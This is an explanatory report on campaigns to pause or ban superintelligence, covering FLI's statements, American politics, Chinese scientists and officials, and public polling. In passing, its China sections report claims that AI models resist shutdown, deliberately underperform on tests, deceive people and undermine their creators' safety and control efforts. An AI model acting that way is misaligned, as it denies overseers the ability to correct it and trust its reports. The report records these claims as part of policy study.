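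Some of these bans would be much easier to define than a ban on superintelligence. The call was also easier for people inside the companies to sign, because the organisers left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The early signatories included Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The organisers wanted an agreement by the end of 2026. They have since reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20, but no agreement.

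Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark signed both the red-lines call and FLI's statement a month later. The two were compatible, but FLI asked for a ban on the companies' main goal, which the red-lines organisers had avoided requesting.

### Why FLI changed its demand

Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) described the 2023 pause as "largely ignored", and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter calling for it had not affected the industry's pace. FLI had decided by 2024 that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. The reasoning, given in Aguirre's essay, is that no company can easily stop alone while the others race, so governments have to stop the companies and then agree among themselves to stop too.

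Others had also given up on voluntary restraint. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety supported the pause letter in 2023, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote, called a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan" and proposed deterrence between states instead.

FLI stopped appealing to the labs because the first pause failed, but it could then have asked governments for a compulsory pause, as PauseAI does. Aguirre's view of control better explains why FLI chose a prohibition. In 2023 FLI expected labs and outside experts to write protocols that would make powerful systems safe. But if nobody can control a superintelligence with present methods, a pause with an end date only postpones the problem. The statement allows for a scientific breakthrough, and so does Aguirre, who hopes that some very different kind of AI might have provable safety properties.

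The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took its new target from the companies' own plans. Its 2023 FAQ described the labs' stated goal as AI "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". The preamble to its 2025 statement said that many leading companies meant to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Tegmark told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, that companies should not pursue such a goal without a regulatory framework. The timing fits this explanation well, since Altman had forecast superintelligence within five years only a month before the statement. Citing the companies' plans also made it harder for the companies, at least, to dismiss the statement as science fiction.

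Critics of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) might suspect that it wanted more allies, and FLI was openly pleased to find them. In its newsletter, it asked who would have predicted that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter. The Center for AI Safety considered the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A ban on superintelligence suits such a broad group because people who like their existing AI tools can support it.

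By changing the demand, FLI gained supporters such as Zvi Mowshowitz. He had declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed, but he signed the statement. He wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that people had for years used the pause letter as "a club" to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, claiming that they must want a pause too. He thought most people with such worries did not. By 2025, then, even people who shared FLI's fears had reason to avoid the word "pause".

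The order of events suggests that the wish for a coalition was not the main reason for the change. ControlAI had proposed a ban the year before FLI's statement and Aguirre had proposed one seven months before it, both in long, demanding plans that few celebrities would have signed. The wish for a coalition better explains why the statement contains none of Aguirre's caps, licences or liability rules, because people who agreed on the aim could easily have argued over any of them.

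### Plans that combine a pause and a ban

A call for prohibition could still include a pause, and the plan in the appendices to Aguirre's essay begins with one. The US government would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 operations, and would urge other countries to do the same. It could lift the pause if those countries refused. Meanwhile, the government would spend about a year setting up a register of runs above 10^25 operations and requiring chip makers to build in controls. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty, after which only international agreement could lift the cap. The pause would give governments time to set up the controls and agreements a ban needs, and the six months proposed in 2023 were too short for that.

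Even FLI's poll, published with the 2025 statement, mixed the two demands. Hardin reported that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Axios reported that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. Hardin and Axios may have been describing a single answer that covered both demands.

PauseAI kept its name and demand, and also signed the red-lines call. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed both that call and FLI's statement, wanted to delay superintelligence to give society more time to prepare. His co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading its development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

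*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's American bill of September 2026, contains both demands. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules for reviewing models. The ban would remain after the pause ended. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would apply much earlier than FLI's definition.

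## Why did conservatives, populists and religious leaders back a ban?

The superintelligence statement had supporters whom few people had associated with AI safety, including the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. O'Brien described their signatures as an attempt by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to appeal to President Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. The broadcasters and clergy who signed had their own reasons, some of which had little to do with whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

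### Bannon and Beck

Bannon was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts *War Room*, a daily show for MAGA activists. Salon (2025) reported that by June 2025 he was calling the heads of AI companies "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". He explained his views at more length in *Steve Bannon*, an interview with Becker from three weeks before the statement's launch.

His first complaint was that technology executives do not believe in the nation-state and want to replace it with networks they run. He also objected to their monopolies, and said that combining private power with state power was the Chinese Communist Party's model. He wanted to break the companies up, and called MAGA "neo-Brandeisians", after Louis Brandeis, the American judge who opposed concentrated corporate power. He complained that businesses wanted to use AI to eliminate jobs without any constraints. His religious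 worry was that AI and biotechnology together would produce enhanced humans, and that families who refused enhancement because they believe God made people in his image would be at a disadvantage.

A ban on superintelligence would do little about the monopolies. Breaking them up might make a ban harder to enforce, since there would be more developers to watch.

Glenn Beck, a radio host who founded Blaze Media, signed on the day the statement came out and interviewed FLI's president, Max Tegmark. He feared that AI would become "a master and not a tool" (*Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*) and expected millions of jobs to change or disappear. He also warned of centralised power and the loss of individual liberty (*Stargate's dark truth*). He does not object to AI that people control, and that Christmas he was promoting a song from his own project, "Glenn AI". According to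 TheBlaze, his outlet, he has proposed a constitutional amendment that would deny AI legal personhood but leave its use in business, science and defence lawful.

Beck pressed Tegmark on China, recalling that a Chinese scientist had gone ahead with something like human cloning. Tegmark answered that the Chinese government had jailed him. (The scientist, He Jiankui, had edited embryos' genes, not cloned anyone.) Beck accepted Tegmark's view that China's leaders would forbid superintelligence out of self-interest, but the gene-editing case also shows that a scientist can act before the authorities stop him.

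### Evangelical leaders

On 21 May 2025, five months before the statement, the evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump about AI. Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that FLI's representatives passed the letter to journalists.

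The ministers asked for an advisory council, not a ban or a pause, in a text that an FLI website hosts as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and wrote of the race for AI, "We must win." The council, which could be a new or existing body, would include people of faith and ethicists and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. The ministers also warned that religious traditions distrust a world in which nobody needs to work.

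In one sentence that went further, the ministers said they wanted tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Moore used almost the same words when he signed the superintelligence statement in October, and added that creating such machines would be immoral and unnecessary. So he did not have to change his mind much to support a ban, although he had gone from asking for advice to asking for a prohibition. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed, but his comment in Hardin's press release was milder. He objected to racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters".

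Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, traced evangelical concern to the belief that God gave humans a special place and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the most "blasphemous endeavors" possible. On that view, proof that a superintelligence was safe would not justify building one. Allen's argument therefore implies a stricter ban than the statement's, which would let developers proceed once they had scientific consensus and public support.

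Other clergy had more ordinary concerns, such as the use of AI to write sermons. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who trains other pastors and signed the May letter, tells his students they may use AI to outline a sermon but not to write the full text.

### Benanti and the Pope

Friar Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, signed the superintelligence statement. FLI's press release names him but doesn't quote him, so the Vatican's publications are a better guide to Catholic thinking. In 2024, Pope Francis asked whether AI would serve humanity or make a few technology giants more powerful. In January 2025, the Vatican warned that replacing God with something people had made was idolatry, and that AI could be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seems to. These concerns apply to today's chatbots as much as to superintelligence, and a ban doesn't follow from them alone.

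Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the industrial revolution. LaPresse (2026) quotes him as writing that people have "an urgent duty to remain profoundly human". Vatican News' *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* reports that he does not consider technology "inherently evil" but thinks it is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of those who design, finance, regulate and use it. He asked people to build it for the common good. The day after signing, he created a commission on AI from seven Vatican institutions, according to *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the encyclical.

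The Pope does not ask for a pause in training or a prohibition on superintelligence in these statements. His appeal to the common good could be used to argue for a ban or, just as easily, for ordinary safety rules. Campaigners for a ban can cite his adviser's support, but not the Pope's.

### The fight over state AI laws

Before FLI published its statement, a dispute about regulation had already made the split on the American right obvious. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year bar on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. People called it "the AI moratorium", although it would have halted state laws, not AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had floated the idea in 2024. According to R Street's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, he modelled it on a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet transactions, and wanted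 to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states.

The House passed the bill before many people had noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was there and would otherwise have voted no. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained that the provision would undo a new law protecting children, and that her legislature would not meet again for two years. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors objected to losing the power to protect their citizens. On 23 June, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a group of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the provision.

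A later version of the moratorium on state AI laws would have made states choose between enforcing those laws and receiving a share of $42 billion in federal broadband funding, according to Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and that it was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta.

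Ted Cruz of Texas, the bar's main backer in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the bar to five years and added some exemptions. After Bannon and others complained to her office, Blackburn abandoned the deal. Early on 1 July she and Cantwell proposed removing the bar, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 (Axios, 2025).

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone had realised the bar lacked the votes to survive, so senators had little reason to keep defending it. The vote is also weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state, and the governors endorsed Trump's vision of American AI dominance in the same letter. The Republican rebels agreed that states should be able to regulate AI, mostly to deal with harms people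 could already see.

The administration tried again in November 2025, this time through a defence spending bill. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis and California's Democratic governor Gavin Newsom among the opponents. Trump then restricted state AI laws by executive order, which the populists could not stop despite their earlier win in the Senate. The Democratic senator Michael Bennet called the order a "dangerous overreach" in his office's *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws*.

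### The conservative case against

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026. He believes that the United States is in a race with China that it could lose by regulating, and that federal rules would hurt American companies and delay the benefits of AI. By January, one White House correspondent counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Three of them opposed the faction that wanted to accelerate AI, which she associated with the investor Marc Andreessen.

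The two sides clashed again in May 2026. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, with hacking abilities so strong that the company limited its release, and officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. In a letter that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published on 18 May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked instead for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation but did not ask for a ban.

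Three days later Trump postponed the order indefinitely, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He had received calls from Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks feared voluntary testing would become licensing in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. In September Trump signed an accord with AI companies, but its commitments are voluntary too.

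Sacks's argument about China is a serious objection to a ban that binds only American companies. It is less persuasive against the May order, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported and which would have been voluntary. His distrust of future regulators was better founded, since Bannon's allies were asking for mandatory approval that same week. Many conservatives also worry about giving the state power over a whole industry, and a ban on superintelligence would need a strong enforcer. Beck has not resolved this difficulty, since he fears centralised power but signed a statement that some central authority would have to carry out.

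### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026 and published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. The declaration repeats the 2025 demand nearly word for word, but as only one of 33 principles. Others would forbid AI designed to improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, deny AI legal personhood, hold developers liable for defects, require chatbots to be tested for effects such as suicidal thoughts in users, and keep AI from replacing families and faith communities.

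Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim endorsed it, as did Ryan Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, and several rabbis and Catholic clergy. Supporters on the left included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America.

Endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is weaker evidence of support for a ban than signing the 2025 statement, which contained only the call for a ban. A teachers' union might have endorsed the declaration mainly for its sections on children. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, said it supported the declaration's overall vision but that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

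The main conservative and religious supporters of limits on AI differ in what they have asked for:

| Supporter | Called for a ban on superintelligence? | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | Break up technology companies; mandatory approval of powerful models |
| Glenn Beck | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | No legal personhood for AI |
| Johnnie Moore | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 | An ethical advisory council |
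| Paolo Benanti | Yes, in 2025 | |
| 17 Republican governors, June 2025 | Not in their letter | Keep states' power to regulate |
| More than 60 Trump allies, May 2026 | Not in their letter | Mandatory testing and approval before release |
| Pope Leo XIV | Not in the appeals described above | Technology built for the common good |

### Officeholders and the alliance with the left

Few of the conservatives who called for a ban held public office. Gizmodo found former congressmen from both parties among the signatories of the 2025 statement. The sitting member of Congress quoted by thezvi was a Democrat, Don Beyer of Virginia, who asked developers and policymakers only to "consider the potential danger". Republicans in office were more willing to work on narrower problems. In March 2026 DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting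 harm from AI companions. Hawley and Huckabee Sanders fought for the states' right to regulate AI, which does not commit them to a ban.

Two politicians on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, wrote the federal bill based on this demand. In September 2026 Sanders argued that it was irresponsible to let companies continue if their own leaders admitted they were losing control, as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

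On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. They agreed that AI could be catastrophic and that AI billionaires had too much power. But *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described their policy proposals as "far apart". Sanders wanted Congress to act. According to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred executive action by Trump. However, Trump had postponed even voluntary testing four months earlier.

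Sanders and Bannon disagreed most about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party first, with no chips or American technology going to China. Cutting off chips might slow Chinese developers, but it would also make China less likely to sign the treaty Sanders wants, and the Chinese government could read it as an attempt to win the AI race.

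Left and right have also disagreed about who should own the companies. Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the largest AI firms, and Beck called this Sanders's worst idea ever, according to TheBlaze's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026). The two sides still agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, a principle Bannon and Beck endorsed a second time in the declaration, but they have not produced a shared plan for stopping anyone from building it.

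## What part have Chinese scientists and institutions played?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have signed calls for a halt or a ban. Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI but have not asked anyone to stop building it. The treaty Bernie Sanders wants would need China's agreement, and opponents of a slowdown often assume China would never give it.

### Signatories of the open letters

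Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the best-known Chinese signatory of the 2023 pause letter. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese remarks on AI risk, he also signed the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, in May 2023. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, signed it too. Zeng later supported the red-lines call of September 2025.

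Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Zhang had signed the superintelligence statement along with a more senior scientist, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He had warned a few months earlier that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

Zeng discussed the statement in February 2026 with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. He thought that training AI on human feedback, the usual way of giving it human values, would probably not work on a superintelligence. He also thought the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest duty to prevent its reckless development. He said it was better "to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety. He did not say in the interview whether he had signed the statement. The state-run China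 Daily carried the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

### The head of Zhipu

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who signed the 2025 statement. Future of Life Institute (2025) identified him as the chief executive of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, the Chinese company that builds the GLM models. FLI checked eight leading developers for signatories and found that he was the only one of their chief executives who had signed. It found no signatories at all from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

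Three weeks before the statement, Zhang had said that superintelligence might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects. He thought the concept was too vague for a precise forecast, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. A ban on systems that outperform everyone at nearly everything would therefore have had little effect on his company in the next few years. Sam Altman had more to lose by signing, because his company was openly trying to build superintelligence.

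Zhipu did not slow down afterwards. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Peng (张鹏)* (2026), and later released GLM-5.3, a 743-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese commentator 周 (2026) reports in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, the best result in the world, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

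None of this violated the statement, because GLM-5.3 is not a superintelligence. But this is harder to reconcile with a text Zhang signed in Beijing in 2024.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

That text came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first in October 2023. The table is based mainly on IDAIS's published signatory lists and summaries.

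| Meeting | Signatories include | Limits agreed | Conditional halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng; Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark | Shut down any system that crosses a red line, with all its copies; developers of the most advanced models must satisfy regulators during training and before release | Yes |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Peng Zhang; Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Five red lines; registration of large training runs; developers must show that their systems will not cross the lines | Yes |
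| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie; Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Developers must show national authorities that systems they develop or deploy will not cross the lines | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo; Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Mandatory safety evaluations; red lines that an international body can help verify | Less clearly |
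| London, 2026 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang; Bengio, Russell | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | No |

The first statement did not define its red lines, but it proposed letting regulators stop a training run. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement in English and Chinese. The English version requires developers to demonstrate safety "to regulators' satisfaction". The Chinese version is slightly more explicit and requires them to prove safety to obtain the regulators' approval. Russell commented that developers who could not do this "cannot build or deploy their systems."

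The scientists drew the lines five months later in Beijing. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
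- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Because developers must prove compliance, these limits amount to a conditional halt. A developer who could not show that a planned model would stay within them would have to stop. The burden of proof is the same as in the 2025 superintelligence statement, but the trigger is dangerous behaviour or ability rather than general intelligence, so the halt could begin much earlier. The first line also has a large gap, because a company whose staff approve each step could still use AI systems to build their successors.

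Zhipu, Peng Zhang's company, has to be judged against the fourth line. GLM-5.3's high score for reasoning about vulnerabilities does not prove that it can carry out a damaging attack on its own, but the Beijing signatories wanted developers to show convincingly that a system could not. They also wanted governments to be able to stop the distribution of dangerous models. Governments can no longer stop the distribution of GLM-5.3, because Zhipu has published the weights.

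The scientists turned to enforcement at Venice, where IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggested that countries could refuse market access to developers from places that did not meet global standards. At the Shanghai meeting, they wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". That comes close to the fifth Beijing red line, yet no government had the shutdown procedure that the first meeting had asked for.

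The London statement was about people misusing AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected attackers with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked for stronger safeguards on frontier models and mentioned loss of control as a later challenge. Governments could agree to these safeguards more easily than to a halt, since both the United States and China want to protect their power grids.

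Many of the Western participants also signed FLI's letters, so the dialogues mostly bring together people who already share a concern. Still, leading Chinese scientists at the dialogues repeatedly agreed in writing that a developer should have to stop if it cannot prove its system safe.

### How close the scientists are to the state

Some of the signatories have good access to the government. Fu Ying and Xue Lan both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue, who is at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. At the Beijing meeting, participants presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

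Fu, Xue and Yao also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Carnegie found the leaders' claim to have official support credible, but the association's exact relationship with the government unclear.

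The Chinese scientists' signatures are better evidence of what Chinese officials have heard than of what those officials have decided. Yao can sign a call for a ban in a personal capacity without committing the government to anything, as Hinton or Bengio can in Canada.

### Official positions

In July 2023, four months after the pause letter, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He was asking for a way to stop AI in an emergency, a much weaker measure than a halt to training.

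The foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative that October. It supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and it encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI, which wants a treaty, quotes all of these statements as promising signs. It chose passages that suit that goal, but the quotations come from official texts and public speeches.

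At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that countries must constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control" and ensure that AI "is always under human control". Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, emphasised his call for a "symphony of global cooperation". The first of Xi's four proposals was open cooperation to drive innovation, and the second was safety. To keep AI under control, he proposed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but he did not propose limiting development.

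On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown. He wanted cooperation with China, but also continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips so that the United States would keep its lead. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

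Guo did not say which part of the essay he was rejecting. "Confrontation" was more likely aimed at the chip restrictions, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents his answer as a response to them. "Fear-mongering", though, sounds like a reply to the warnings about AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only appeared to be about global security.

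Guo's tone was milder the next day. Asked about the American calls to slow down, he said China took AI's inherent risks seriously and wanted to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). He cited a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a state standards committee had released the day before. The committee raised much the same fears that Guo had seemed to dismiss. It wrote that AI showed "a self-accelerating trend" of recursive self-improvement and that its speed might exceed human control. It also discussed reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming on tests.

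Xi and Trump met in Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) reported that the White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Neither side promised to limit AI development.

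The strongest official warning came on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网 (2026), repeated the passage in a short extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, so the editors were not trying to play it down.

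青原's essay calls on governments to set safety red lines that nobody may cross, but it does not call for a pause. It also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, objects to imposing one regulatory model on every country, and criticises unilateral export controls.

### Would China join a slowdown?

The best evidence that China would refuse a pause is what its companies have done. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and the model ranked fourth of 189 in one independent comparison, according to 周. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in August. Both companies published their models' weights, as did Zhipu. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, looked for Chinese counterparts to the essays in which American lab leaders warn about AI's risks, and found none.

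The state has reasons to want these releases to continue, because a halt would interrupt a commercial and diplomatic success. *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (张, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, presents open Chinese models as a service to developing countries. It also reports that weekly use of Chinese models had overtaken that of American ones on OpenRouter, which offers access to many companies' models.

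How much it would interrupt depends on the limit. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters on each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the amount in the first example of a training run above, the usual formula gives

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

On the same assumption, V4 Pro took about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP and GLM-5.3 about 3.6 × 10^24. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 would have stopped all three models, while a cap at GPT-4's estimated level would have allowed them. A cap at the American frontier would help Chinese companies catch up at first, but it could leave China permanently behind if the United States also kept its chip restrictions.

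Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is, if Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" China's response to Amodei is consistent with her account, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer of equal limits. President Trump was not making such an offer. The day after Amodei's essay, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and played down the calls for a slowdown.

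In a span of five months, Xi, a state standards committee and the party's journal all warned about loss of control over AI. These warnings are also some evidence against the claim that China would never take part. They might have been meant to make China look responsible, or to gain influence over global rules while Chinese companies catch up. But a government that had ruled out any limit would have little reason to tell its own officials, in Chinese, that AI might threaten human survival.

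Nothing in the record shows that China is ready to agree to a slowdown soon, but the evidence doesn't establish that it never will. 青原 recommends building trust through easier subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Limits on frontier training would come much later.

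## How much public support do the polls show?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and most support a specific pause or ban when pollsters describe one. But that support can fall below half when pollsters also offer strict safety rules as an alternative, and very few Americans rank AI among the issues they care about most.

### The first polls

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 American adults about the pause letter on 3 April, five days after the press first reported it. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked whether respondents would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It found 69% in favour (41% strongly) and 13% against.

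The question mentioned the letter's supporters but no opponents, which might have made people more likely to say yes. YouGov checked this in a second survey by splitting people into three groups. One read about the supporters, one about supporters and opponents, and one got no background. Support was between 58% and 61% in every group, so the description of the letter made little difference.

The share of people without an opinion made a larger difference. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists further YouGov results of 56% and 80% support for a six-month pause. About a quarter of people in the first survey took neither side, compared with almost nobody in the second. Among people who took a side, support was between 72% and 84% in all of these YouGov surveys.

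Support was lower when pollsters described the pause as compulsory or gave people the arguments against it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed people messages for and against a pause on AI research, and 51% then supported it while 25% opposed it. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank that advocates limits on AI, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it.

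The AI Policy Institute got a much higher figure by asking about the speed of AI development. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reports that 72% of the 1,001 voters YouGov surveyed in July 2023 wanted to slow AI down, while only 8% wanted to speed it up. People who want AI to develop more slowly may not want the law to stop it.

### One ban, two majorities

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report, shows which of two policies respondents chose when they had to pick one.

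| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

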